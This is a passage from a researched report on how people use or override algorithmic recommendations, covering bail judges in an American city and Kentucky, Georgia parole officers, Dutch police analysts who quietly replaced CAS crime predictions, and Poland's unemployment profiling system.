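The judge sees these scores in a report that also contains facts the algorithm does not use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant is homeless and any warning from the court officer who prepared the report. Judges can override the recommendation for any reason, and did so in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the people the algorithm would have released, and released 54 per cent of those it would have detained. The study counts defendants who cannot pay their bail as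 detained. Judges usually decided from the report, before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked no questions.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Misconduct data exist only for the people judges chose to release. A judge's mistake is therefore visible if she releases someone who then commits a robbery, but nobody will find out if she jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble and come back to court.

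Comparing a judge with an algorithm is hard because the algorithm would have released some of the people she jailed, and no one can observe how they would have behaved. Similar defendants whom judges released are not a reliable substitute, since judges may have released them for good reasons that are missing from the data. Making assumptions about the detained defendants does not help much either. Angelova and colleagues calculated the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm, first assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well and then that every one would have behaved badly. Depending on the assumption, the share could be anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

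The missing outcomes also distort accountability. Newspapers and voters can see a judge's mistaken releases but not her needless detentions, so she has a reason to be cautious, like the caseworker in the invented office.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

A judge may override the algorithm because she is willing to accept more risk than its designers were. She may instead disagree with it about which defendants are risky. Only the disagreement about who is risky tests her skill at prediction. Angelova and colleagues isolate it by asking how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as the judge. For judge *j* they calculate

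Δ*M*ⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎,

where *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people she released and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is the rate the algorithm would have produced at her release rate. If she merely prefers to release more people but ranks them as the algorithm does, the difference is zero. A positive number means that her overrides made her decisions less accurate.

In an invented example, a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 commit misconduct. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, 68 of whom the judge also released.

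| | Judge's list | Algorithm's list |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 68 people, 10 commit misconduct | 68 people, 10 commit misconduct |
| On one list only | 12 people, 6 commit misconduct | 12 people, outcome unknown |
| Total | 80 people, 16 commit misconduct (20%) | 80 people, total unknown |

The judge jailed the 12 people who appear only on the algorithm's list. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, Angelova and colleagues use the fact that the court assigns judges by shift. Which judge a defendant gets is therefore close to random, so different judges see similar groups of people.

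The first step is to compare how other judges treated the defendants whose scores were low enough for the algorithm's list. Suppose the misconduct rate was 13 per cent for judges who released 80 per cent of this group, and 14 per cent for judges who released 90 per cent. Extending the line to a judge who released all of them gives 15 per cent. On a list of 80 people, that is 12 cases of misconduct. Ten of those cases came from the 68 people on both lists, so the 12 jailed defendants would have added about 2. The invented judge's Δ*M* is 20 − 15 = 5 percentage points. She released 12 other people in place of those 12, which led to four more cases of misconduct with the same number of people jailed.

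The second step repeats this for many score cut-offs, so that every judge can be compared with the algorithm at her own release rate. The last step estimates how many judges do better or worse than the algorithm after allowing for chance, which can make a judge with few cases look good or bad.

The method depends on the line predicting reasonably well what would happen if a judge released everyone in the group. At most cut-offs, many judges in the city released nearly everyone, so the line does not have to extend far. The method also assumes that the judges were trying to prevent misconduct and not pursuing some other aim.

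### What the city's overrides achieved

The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. An estimated 90 per cent of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Roughly 69 per cent of the judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, although this estimate is much less precise (standard error 14 points). Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same headline result.

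The algorithm beat most judges without being very good. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 14.7 per cent of defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. If it released only the people the algorithm recommended releasing, the rate would be 13.8 per cent. These figures imply that about four in five of the people the algorithm would detain would return to court without a new arrest. That is a rough calculation from two uncertain estimates, but it is a reason not to treat a recommendation to detain as a finding that someone is dangerous.

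If courts released everyone, the misconduct rate would be about 15 per cent, lower than the 15.9 per cent among the people judges released. Total misconduct would still rise, from about 13 cases for every 100 people arrested to about 15, because judges released only 83 per cent of defendants. Releasing everyone would also free about 1,950 more people a year, which Angelova and colleagues value at $58 million in recovered earnings and government benefits. Using the algorithm's choices instead of the judges' at existing release rates would prevent about 300 offences a year, a benefit worth $2.8 million. On these figures, how many people a court releases matters far more than how accurately it chooses them, and a risk score cannot settle how many it should release.

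The remaining 10 per cent of judges did better than the algorithm, though this estimate has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero. But performance seems to reflect skill as well as luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose predicted rate was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second.

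The more accurate judges also tended to be fairer, by a measure that compares how often a judge releases white and non-white defendants who have the same chance of misconduct. About a third of all the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm.

### What the better judges did differently

Experience, political party, a law degree and a background as a prosecutor did not predict how well a judge performed, and neither did how often the judge overrode the algorithm. The one exception was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. That group includes every judge who, based on the data, had at least a 10 per cent chance of having beaten the algorithm, so it is broader than the 10 per cent who beat it.

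High-skill and low-skill judges used the facts in the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used the other facts in the report. Low-skill judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more willing to release people for whom the court officer had flagged an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a witness, although those warnings did predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, low-skill judges said they gave more weight to race, while high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

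Low-skill judges also reacted more to alarming news. Angelova and colleagues studied bail decisions after police arrested a defendant on pretrial release for a killing or another serious violent crime. Low-skill judges cut their release rate for unrelated defendants by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges barely changed theirs. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released did not detectably fall. The extra caution mainly affected people the algorithm recommended releasing.

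Some of the judges' apparent skill may come from the conditions they set for the people they released. High-skill judges relied less on money bail and more often ordered drug treatment or supervision. If treatment reduces misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is risky. The statistical model treats each defendant's behaviour after release as fixed, so it cannot fully separate better prediction from the effects of release conditions. Setting effective conditions would still be a worthwhile use of discretion, and a recommendation to release or detain does not cover it.

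### When a recommendation shares the blame

These results show what judges do with a recommendation, but not how much the recommendation itself changes their decisions. Kentucky provided a test in June 2011, when a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could already hear whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk, and the formula for the risk score stayed the same. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

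Albright used records of about 131,000 cases to compare people just below the cut-off, with 13 points, and people just above it, with 14. After the law, judges were 12.7 percentage points more likely to release people below the cut-off without money bail than people above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, partly because judges heard "moderate" for the lower group and "high" for the other, so it grew by 6.2 percentage points.

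The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the 6.2 points might come from judges hearing it for the first time. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation was the same on both sides. The results suggested that judges had already been using the risk level in about 80 per cent of cases. After allowing for the other cases, she attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation alone. Just above the cut-off, 16 per cent of people got out without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

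Albright's explanation for the recommendation's effect is that it made a mistaken release less damaging to the judge's reputation. If it had affected judges only by telling them how risky a defendant was, it should have changed nothing for judges who already knew. In Albright's model, a judge compares the expected damage to her reputation from each choice. For releasing a defendant, this is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame she would receive for it. For demanding money bail, it is the chance that the defendant stays in jail multiplied by any criticism that brings.

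Suppose a defendant has a 15 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and the blame would be a loss of 20 units to the judge. Release then has an expected loss of 3 units. If money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, which would be a loss of 4 units to her, its expected loss is 2, so she sets money bail. A recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature. If that halves the blame to 10 units, the expected loss from release falls to 1.5 and she releases him, although her view of the defendant has not changed.

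Albright did not measure blame directly. Judges might also have followed the recommendation because it was easier or because they thought elected lawmakers were entitled to set bail policy. Her support for the liability explanation is partly anecdotal, including reports that New York judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Elsewhere she claims more generally that recommendations change the consequences of certain decisions for the decision-maker. According to Albright's CV, the paper was still under revision for a journal in December 2025.

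If she is right, a recommendation can correct the bias that comes from seeing only one kind of mistake. It also moves some responsibility to the people who chose the cut-off, which may be where it belongs. Before the law, 90 per cent of Kentucky defendants were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32 per cent of them without money bail. To match judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It chose a cut-off of 14 because it wanted more people released, and voters could identify the lawmakers responsible more easily than they could identify an analyst who had set the same number inside a software package.

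Sharing the blame can also leave nobody accountable for a decision. If a released defendant hurts someone, the judge can point to the recommendation, and the legislature can reply that she was free to override it. Kentucky judges had that freedom, and they still demanded money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it. They only had to give a court officer a reason by phone, and it could be as short as "flight risk". Such a brief reason would give a forum very little to examine.

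A general push towards leniency also does not ensure that everyone benefits equally. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that a pretrial tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in release, and that judges tend to follow such tools more for some types of defendants than for others.

### Judges facing an election

Many American judges have to win elections, so voters can hold them to account. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, used competitive partisan elections to test whether this scrutiny improves judges' use of the tool. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, but their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct rates changed little.

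Albright's model would predict this pattern. A judge's opponents can easily attack her for releasing someone against a recommendation to detain, but not for jailing someone unnecessarily. The study tested only partisan elections, so it does not show that all scrutiny fails. A reviewer using the method described above could estimate a court's needless detentions as well as its mistaken releases.

Judges overrode the tool less often before an election, but they may have become more cautious about their own careers. The lower override rate was therefore not, by itself, evidence of better judgement.

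### Overrides in parole supervision

Evidence from parole appears to favour overrides. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines people released from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015. A tool scored each person from 1 to 10 and recommended one of three supervision levels, which parole officers could override. The analysis used 8,352 cases with scores near the cutoffs between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than recommended in 1,254 of these cases and lighter supervision in 941.

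People supervised more strictly than recommended were between 5.2 and 8.0 percentage points less likely to be arrested for a new crime within three years, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. Lighter supervision than recommended had no significant effect. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers used their discretion well, because they more closely supervised people who needed it and saved the agency work on others without any clear increase in crime.

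The evidence for this is weaker than the bail evidence. Officers did not choose at random whom to supervise more strictly. The people they chose had more past arrests for violence than people whose officers followed the tool, but they were slightly older and had fewer past arrests for felonies, drugs and property crimes. Some of them might have stayed out of trouble anyway. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers were picking people with a higher risk of reoffending, which would make the true benefit larger than it looks. That is possible, but some of the differences in criminal history suggest a higher risk and others a lower one. Powell works for the Georgia agency whose officers the study assesses.

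Even if stricter supervision reduced crime, officers may not have been better than the tool at choosing who should receive it, because stricter supervision might have helped anyone with a similar score. To test the officers' judgement, a study would have to compare the people they selected with an equal number selected by the tool, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail.

### Whether courts should restrict overrides

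The bail results support a simple argument for making most recommendations binding. In the city Angelova and colleagues studied, the law gives judges one aim, and the typical judge's overrides work against it. A court cannot tell from a judge's experience or qualifications whether she is an exception. Elections do not seem to help. A court could therefore require judges to follow the algorithm, or allow an override only if a second judge agreed. Angelova and colleagues think most decision-makers might do better by strictly following the recommendation, but they do not recommend a single policy for every court.

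Judges may have aims other than accuracy. They may care more about preventing violence than about missed court dates, or accept more risk to treat racial groups fairly. Angelova and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. Their results were similar when they counted only violent crime or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In every group they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Less accurate judges also tended to be less racially fair, so they were not trading accuracy for fairness.

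The objection is stronger where the law gives judges wider aims. A judge sentencing an offender may consider several purposes, and a tool that predicts only reoffending covers just part of her job. Data can show how well she serves each purpose, but not how much weight each should have.

Restricting overrides would also prevent the skilled minority of judges from using what they know. In the study, the high-skill group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the algorithm, while the low-skill group increased it by 3.5. Because the low-skill group handled more of the work, a rule that bound every judge would still reduce misconduct on average. Binding only the weaker judges would be better, but a court would first have to identify them. Angelova and colleagues consider most of the individual estimates too imprecise to rank the judges reliably, even with about 600 cases per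 judge.

They suggest teaching judges which facts to ignore, adding the useful facts to the algorithm, and giving judges regular feedback about released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. But a judge who hears only about releases that went wrong will learn to release fewer people.

Another objection to binding judges to a risk score is that a court owes a defendant reasons he can answer. If a judge jails a man because he threatened a witness, he can deny the threat or offer to stay away from the witness. But if the judge jails him because he scored 6 and the rules required it, he can dispute only the points that make up the score. Misconduct rates can't test this objection, because it would hold even if giving reasons did not make decisions more accurate.

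But it describes a better hearing than many of these defendants received. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges had usually decided before the defendant appeared on the screen. Courts that want to defend overrides on this ground would have to give the defendant a reason and a chance to answer it, and record the reason. Angelova and colleagues could only infer the judges' reasons from patterns in their decisions and from the survey. With a written record, a court could check a reason such as "no telephone number" against the data, as Allegheny could have checked its staff's beliefs about welfare.

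A binding rule would also make the algorithm harder to check. Researchers know something about how high-risk defendants behave after release because judges overrode the recommendation to detain in more than half of those cases. If judges had to follow the recommendation, they would jail every high-risk defendant, and nobody could find out how many would have returned for trial.

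## Dutch police: intelligence officers who translate crime predictions

Unlike caseworkers or bail judges, who read risk scores themselves, the Dutch police managers who decided where to send patrols rarely looked at the software meant to guide them. Intelligence officers read its crime predictions and turned them into advice. At one station, these officers at first copied out the predictions but eventually replaced them with their own conclusions, and the managers did not notice.

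In *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, Waardenburg (2021) describes how this happened. She spent 31 months at the station, from October 2016 to April 2019, including 565 hours observing an intelligence department of about 15 people. She also interviewed intelligence officers, managers, patrol officers and the software's developers. She published the study with Huysman and Sergeeva as *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*.

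### What the system predicted

The software was called the Crime Anticipation System, or CAS. The police began the project in 2012 with three data scientists, who modeled it on the American product PredPol. By building their own version, the police avoided sharing sensitive data with a company and could choose which variables to include. They left out data about individuals to prevent profiling.

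CAS divided the country into squares measuring 125 metres by 125 metres. For each square it estimated the chance of common, usually reported crimes such as burglary and car theft. The data scientists trained it on three years of records, using 47 predictive variables. Nineteen described the population, such as the average house price and the number of one-parent households, and 28 described past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. The technique was logistic regression, which in its standard form calculates a probability

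*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₇*x*₄₇.

Each *x* is the value of one variable in a square, and each *b* is a weight that the software estimates from past data. The higher the sum *z*, the higher the probability. Each week CAS produced a map that showed the riskiest squares in colour, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

In 2015 the police tested CAS in five large cities. Evaluators from the police academy noticed that intelligence officers had started to produce the predictions for local managers. Until then these officers had worked in a back office, searching databases for colleagues. The job had low status and required no knowledge of technology or police work. The evaluators proposed that the officers should update each prediction after events such as a burglar's arrest, add useful details and explain why the crime was likely. The data scientists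 agreed, although they saw no need for the officers to understand the model and nobody had explained its predictions to them.

### Messengers

Waardenburg calls the officers "messengers" in their first period with CAS. Managers wanted a weekly overview, which at first took an officer a day or two to prepare. The officer had to select 42 time slots for each of four crime types and type every prediction into a document, with the crime, day, time and neighbourhood. A typical week's list contained 28 time slots and 56 locations.

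The officers added no explanations and left nothing out, because they were afraid of dropping a prediction that might come true. One officer, whom Waardenburg calls Eva, told a management meeting that she had struggled to interpret the predictions and had decided to take CAS "at face value". She assumed the managers knew the reasons for the predictions, but they saw only a long list without reasons. One manager said they were quick to ignore such broad predictions.

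### Interpreters

The officers then tried to find out what the predictions were based on, so that they could recommend a suitable response. An officer called Fred explained that he could suggest sending a patrol if a square was red because of past burglaries, but would rather warn residents to improve their locks if it was red because wealthy people lived there.

The intelligence officers asked the data scientists for a tool that showed the reasons for each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables. They said that the algorithm could not easily show the reasons for a prediction, and that its mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning.

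There is reason to doubt this, because logistic regression is one of the easier kinds of model to interpret. An analyst can multiply each variable's weight by its value in a square, compare the result with that for an average square and list the largest differences. The list would explain the score but not why burglars chose the street, and it could mislead where variables overlap. But it would be close to what the officers had asked for. Waardenburg considers CAS opaque in practice even to its developers, because of the amount of data and the number of predictions, yet she also describes it as a relatively simple algorithm. Part of the obstacle seems to have been organisational. The data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

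Since the officers could not inspect the model, they examined the police records it had learned from to find out, for example, why CAS so often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who came home from work to find a break-in could give the police only a range of times, such as 8:00 to 18:00. The officers concluded that CAS used the start of the range. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that their own was the only scientifically proven one. Another officer reported that CAS was predicting car break-ins where cars were not allowed. A data scientist answered that the place was a parking area.

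The intelligence officers had more success with their police colleagues. They took printed predictions to patrol officers and asked about the locks, the street lighting and the people who lived there. Managers told the intelligence officers to present fewer, more concrete predictions and to name suspects if possible. The intelligence officers cut the weekly list to five time slots and two locations. They added notes about student housing, outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts, and sometimes the name and photograph of a person who had been active in the area.

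These notes gave managers a reason to act, but the officers could not know whether that reason had anything to do with the score. By naming suspects, the officers also put back the kind of information that the police had kept out of CAS to prevent profiling. They also deleted burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before, so they would have thrown away a correct warning of a new series.

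The managers thought the advice had become much more useful. The station won a national award after burglaries fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg points out that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. Without a comparison, nobody could tell whether CAS, the officers' additions or neither had helped. The managers nevertheless gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of their regular meetings.

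### Curators

The officers still could not explain why CAS predicted what it did. The head of their department suggested that they rely on their own expertise instead. The local IT desk built an Excel tool at their request for storing and labelling police reports. It showed past patterns but made no predictions. It calculated burglary times as a weighted average of the whole time range in each report, which the officers found easier to explain than the times from CAS.

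Waardenburg calls the officers "curators" in this period, when they chose the problem themselves. One spent much of a Sunday labelling reports of car break-ins until she saw a pattern. Another said they first identified a problem and then checked whether CAS supported their judgement.

Managers received a single slide. One such slide advised them to test road users for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights, mainly at certain locations, and gave no source for the advice. Managers looked at their phones during the presentations and then usually did what the intelligence officers recommended. They still believed they were using CAS. In an email, they announced they were placing a specialised team in an area for two weeks "based on the home and car burglary predictions". The head of the intelligence department did not want to correct them and told his staff, "We should keep these choices away from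 police management."

The detailed observations come from one station, so they cannot show how common this was. But by the end of Waardenburg's fieldwork, intelligence officers at the regional and national meetings she attended were also talking about the need to replace predictions.

### Why the role grew

Michel Crozier's theory from the sociology of organisations helps explain how a low-status back office gained so much influence. He studied a state-owned industrial monopoly in France that had rules for almost everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they decided when and how to do it, which gave them power over people who outranked them. They kept that power as long as their work appeared to follow the rules.

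Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*, apply Crozier's idea to software. They argue that discretion is concentrated wherever people remain uncertain about how an algorithm works or what its output means. In one of their examples, a system in Los Angeles automatically ranked homeless people for housing, but staff had to decide how to record each person's survey answers, and different agencies recorded them differently. The staff therefore had power over a decision that was supposed to be automatic.

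The theory fits the Dutch officers in most respects. Managers could not act on a coloured square until somebody explained it, and nobody else wanted that job. However, Crozier's maintenance workers could repair the machines, while the officers never learned how CAS worked. The officers could settle the managers' uncertainty about where to send people because they had access to police records and had learned what managers wanted. Once they could do this without CAS, they no longer needed to interpret it.

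Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest that designers should sometimes preserve such points of uncertainty so that people can correct an algorithm's errors. They also warn that this discretionary work easily goes unrecognised, because formal rules make a system look impartial. In the Dutch station, the officers found what looked like real errors, but the managers, who thought they were following an algorithm, did not recognise the officers' discretion.

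### Who could question the officers

The managers were the obvious forum because they received the advice and could have asked for its basis or rejected it. But the slide did not show whether a recommendation came from CAS, a pattern in the Excel tool or an officer's own view, and each source calls for different questions. A manager who doubts a CAS prediction needs to know how often such predictions come true. If the recommendation rests on an officer's reading of burglary reports, the manager should ask the officer which reports she read and what she left out.

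The managers share the blame for this, because they had asked for as little information as possible and showed no interest in the evidence. Waardenburg links their attitude to a police culture that values brevity and action, and suggests that other users, such as radiologists, might demand more evidence.

The head of the intelligence department knew about the substitution and could question his staff, but he had encouraged it and wanted to keep it from the managers. The data scientists thought the officers were making CAS's predictions meaningful and left the details to the stations. Patrol officers had no part in choosing the locations, yet they had to account for themselves more than the people who chose them. One patrol officer said his team now had to report at the end of a shift that they had visited the predicted place.

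The officers also had more freedom than the staff in Allegheny County, where a supervisor who overrode a mandatory flag had to document the reason. The evaluators had told the intelligence officers to interpret predictions, but had not told them to discard any. Officers could discard a prediction without a form or signature, and without putting anyone's career at risk. Discarding predictions also made CAS harder to assess. If burglaries fell in places the officers had chosen themselves, managers could wrongly credit the algorithm.

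Waardenburg recommends setting clear limits on this work and monitoring it closely, so that officers who interpret the predictions do not end up replacing them with their own judgment. Even a line on each slide saying where the advice came from would have given the managers something to question.

### The case for local correction

The officers' work can also look like what the police needed. Managers ignored the raw predictions and used the edited ones. Someone with local knowledge would notice the problems with morning burglaries and places without cars, which a distant developer might miss. The police had also asked the officers to add information from other sources. The Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public list of its algorithms, describes this as the human part of the process, in which staff combine the predictions with other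 police information and turn them into a recommendation.

Some practitioners defend the arrangement in similar terms. *3 misverstanden over predictive policing*, an article on the site Website voor de politie, argues that the police team, not the system, decides where officers go. Its example is car break-ins in the parking garages of central Utrecht in 2018, which showed up in both the crime figures and CAS. The article argues that such data are useful for understanding the causes of the problem.

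This is a good argument for interpreting predictions, and perhaps for overruling them, but it does not justify hiding that someone has done so. It also assumes that the officers' corrections improved on the map. They may have, but the station kept no comparison that could show it. The bail judges also had local information, and most of their overrides made their decisions less accurate.

### Responsibility among the data scientists

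In a later study, *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, Fest, Schaefer and colleagues (2023) examined Netherlands Police staff who work with data and algorithms, whom they call system-level bureaucrats. These staff used discretion and cared about public values, but they also found many arguments for playing down their responsibility. The data scientists behind CAS did something similar when they left officers to explain the predictions with only the map.

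Isabelle Donatz-Fest, that study's lead author, has since examined how the police try to organise responsibility. In an interview with Utrecht University, *How the Dutch police aim to use algorithms responsibly*, she says that data scientists usually have little or no experience of front-line police work, and that they can move an algorithm to the next stage too soon because of deadlines. For *Values? Camera? Action!* (Donatz-Fest, 2025), she followed MONOcam, an AI camera system the police use in traffic enforcement. She found that designing a system around public values did not guarantee that daily use would respect them. The police improved MONOcam in response to her findings.

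Organisations often respond to a problem like this by writing a rule or appointing someone to deal with it. Donatz-Fest, in *Organizing for Responsible Algorithmization*, finds that this "bureaucratic response" can both help and hinder responsible use. She recommends combining it with practical short-term fixes and longer-term changes to the organisation. The CAS evaluators had chosen a bureaucratic solution when they gave an existing group of staff a new procedure, and for years this made it look as if someone was explaining the predictions.

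### The end of CAS

The police introduced CAS nationwide in 2017 and stopped using it in December 2025. NL Times reports in *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS* that the police found the system's operational value unclear because it had never had clear goals or measurable criteria for success.

By then the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, had questioned the algorithm, though not the officers. It found in 2022 that CAS did not meet certain basic requirements. ANP reports in *Politie gestopt met algoritme dat criminaliteit voorspelde* that the Court warned that the police had checked some neighbourhoods more intensively in the past, which was likely to skew the predictions.

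In March 2026 the justice minister answered questions from a member of parliament (*Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). He said that CAS had contributed positively in several police teams, but that correcting its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth. The police had received warnings about possible discrimination, including from Amnesty International, but no reports that it had occurred. He acknowledged that CAS results might have led to closer surveillance of some neighbourhoods.

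The minister also offered reassurance that CAS had only ever given probabilities for areas, never for people, and that the police had always needed additional information and human judgement before acting on them. Both statements can be true of the station that Waardenburg studied, but they omit that officers there added suspects' names to the area predictions and gradually substituted their own judgement for the predictions they were supposed to check.

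The police have archived the data, code and documentation for five years and will then destroy them. An investigator might use the archive to work out what CAS predicted for a particular square in 2018. To find out what the managers at this station acted on, the investigator would also need the officers' slides and Excel files.

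## Job centres and benefit offices: discretion left unused in Poland and removed in Australia

The Dutch intelligence officers discarded predictions without any instruction that allowed it. Clerks in Polish job centres, by contrast, rarely changed a computer's results even though they had explicit authority to do so. The computer sorted unemployed people into three groups from 2014 to 2019. Australia removed staff from most of the work of calculating welfare debts. Under the scheme, known as Robodebt, the government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing.

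### Three profiles in Poland

Polish job centres had little help to offer, and in 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people received training, a subsidised job or similar support. The law gave priority to people at greater risk in the labour market, but about 90 per cent of the unemployed fell into one of the priority groups, so in practice staff chose who got help. Policymakers presented an algorithm as a way to standardise these choices across the country and spend money more efficiently, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020) by the Warsaw sociologists Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Marianna Zieleńska.

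The algorithm used a questionnaire with 24 items. The software filled in eight of them, such as age, gender and education, from existing records. The clerk asked the other 16 in an interview and matched each reply to an answer on a fixed list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied them by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs. The clerk saw the resulting profile but not the formula.

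| Profile | Typical members | What it opened or closed |
|---|---|---|
| I | Well-qualified people likely to find work soon | Job placement, and some other help if the office thought it justified |
| II | People who lacked skills or education but seemed promising | The widest choice of programmes, with the loss of all entitlements as a possible penalty for not cooperating |
| III | People with serious difficulties, such as chronic disease, disability or addiction | No duty to look for work and no right to the regular programmes; the special programmes meant for them hardly existed |

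HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, reported in January 2018 that 2 per cent of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third. People in the third profile were ineligible for most of the help that a job centre could give.

A clerk could have good reasons to disagree with a profile. The questionnaire allowed only one main reason for registering at the job centre, although people often have several. It also counted willingness to work without a contract as a sign of readiness for the labour market, even though Polish law requires employers to put contracts in writing.

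The cut-offs also had little to do with people's needs. An internal ministry report set a goal of putting 20 per cent of people in the first profile, 60 per cent in the second and 20 per cent in the third, and officials tested versions of the formula on pilot data until one produced roughly that split. In 2015 they quietly changed the target to 15, 70 and 15 per cent. The ministry estimated that this affected the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed. The shares that HIIG reported match neither target. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) concluded in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards because it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and fitted its formula to assumptions made in advance.

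### Why clerks rarely used their authority

According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by Jędrzej Niklas, early statistics showed that clerks overrode the result in just under 1 per cent of cases. Later research put the figure below 4 per cent. Supervisors in Allegheny County overrode their tool's mandatory flags far more often.

In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) also found that frontline staff criticised the algorithm but hesitated to correct it. The low rate therefore does not mean that clerks thought the profiles were right.

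AlgorithmWatch reports that clerks mostly lacked the time to consider each result and feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The software made both problems worse because, as in the invented family services office, only a clerk who changed the result had to enter a justification. An override therefore took longer and left reasons that a supervisor could criticise.

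A successful override might also achieve little. Moving a woman from the third profile to the second let her apply for training, but most offices had few training places. A clerk would have had to spend time and accept some personal risk without knowing whether she would get one.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska trace the reluctance to ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local managers, working conditions and differences between individual clerks. *How Context Matters* (2025), a later analysis of the same system, groups the influences under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Both works dispute the common view that people defer to computers mainly because of a mental weakness such as automation bias. Training in scepticism would have done little for clerks who were already sceptical.

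Some clerks also disagreed with the software without overriding it, by choosing questionnaire answers that would produce the profile they wanted. A clerk who thought a man with a bad back deserved training could record his main obstacle as a lack of skills instead of his health. The software recorded such cases as agreement, so the official override rate understates how much discretion clerks used, and it is impossible to say by how much.

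This workaround may have helped some people the formula treated badly, but it made clerks less accountable than an open override would have. It left no reasons to examine, and a clerk could use it just as easily against a person she disliked. It also put false answers into the data the ministry used to evaluate the system. The ministry had wanted a uniform national procedure, but AlgorithmWatch describes wide variation between offices. In many of them the computer in effect made the decision, in others the profile was one part of a broader assessment, and some clerks adjusted the result to what the unemployed person wanted.

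### The end of profiling

Unemployed people had no legal right to learn how the computer had reached their profile or to demand that a human reconsider it, though many complained through administrative courts and procedures. The statute and the ministry's regulation described the profiles in general terms. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) that the selection rules existed only in the software.

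The ministry refused to publish the scoring rules, saying that people would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, went to court and won access to them in 2016. A few people did use the published rules to improve their results, but publication also allowed outsiders to compare the formula with the law. The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, concluded that the system was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile.

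Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the profiling law before the Constitutional Tribunal. The Commissioner's office (RPO) objected in its notice, *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, that the law allowed the use of personal data without proper guarantees of protection. The Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in the statute which data the tool could use, rather than leaving this to a ministerial regulation. The government then abolished profiling by December 2019.

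The ruling was narrow. Parliament could have satisfied it by copying the list of data into a statute and keeping the formula, the target shares and the unused override. The Tribunal did at least direct its questions to the ministry, which was in control. Research on the shift of discretion to designers usually focuses on programmers and data analysts, but in Poland the ministry had made the main choices, most of them before the law existed. It had a first version of the scoring by January 2013, more than a year before parliament passed the statute that the scoring supposedly put into effect.

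### Overrides as a limited budget

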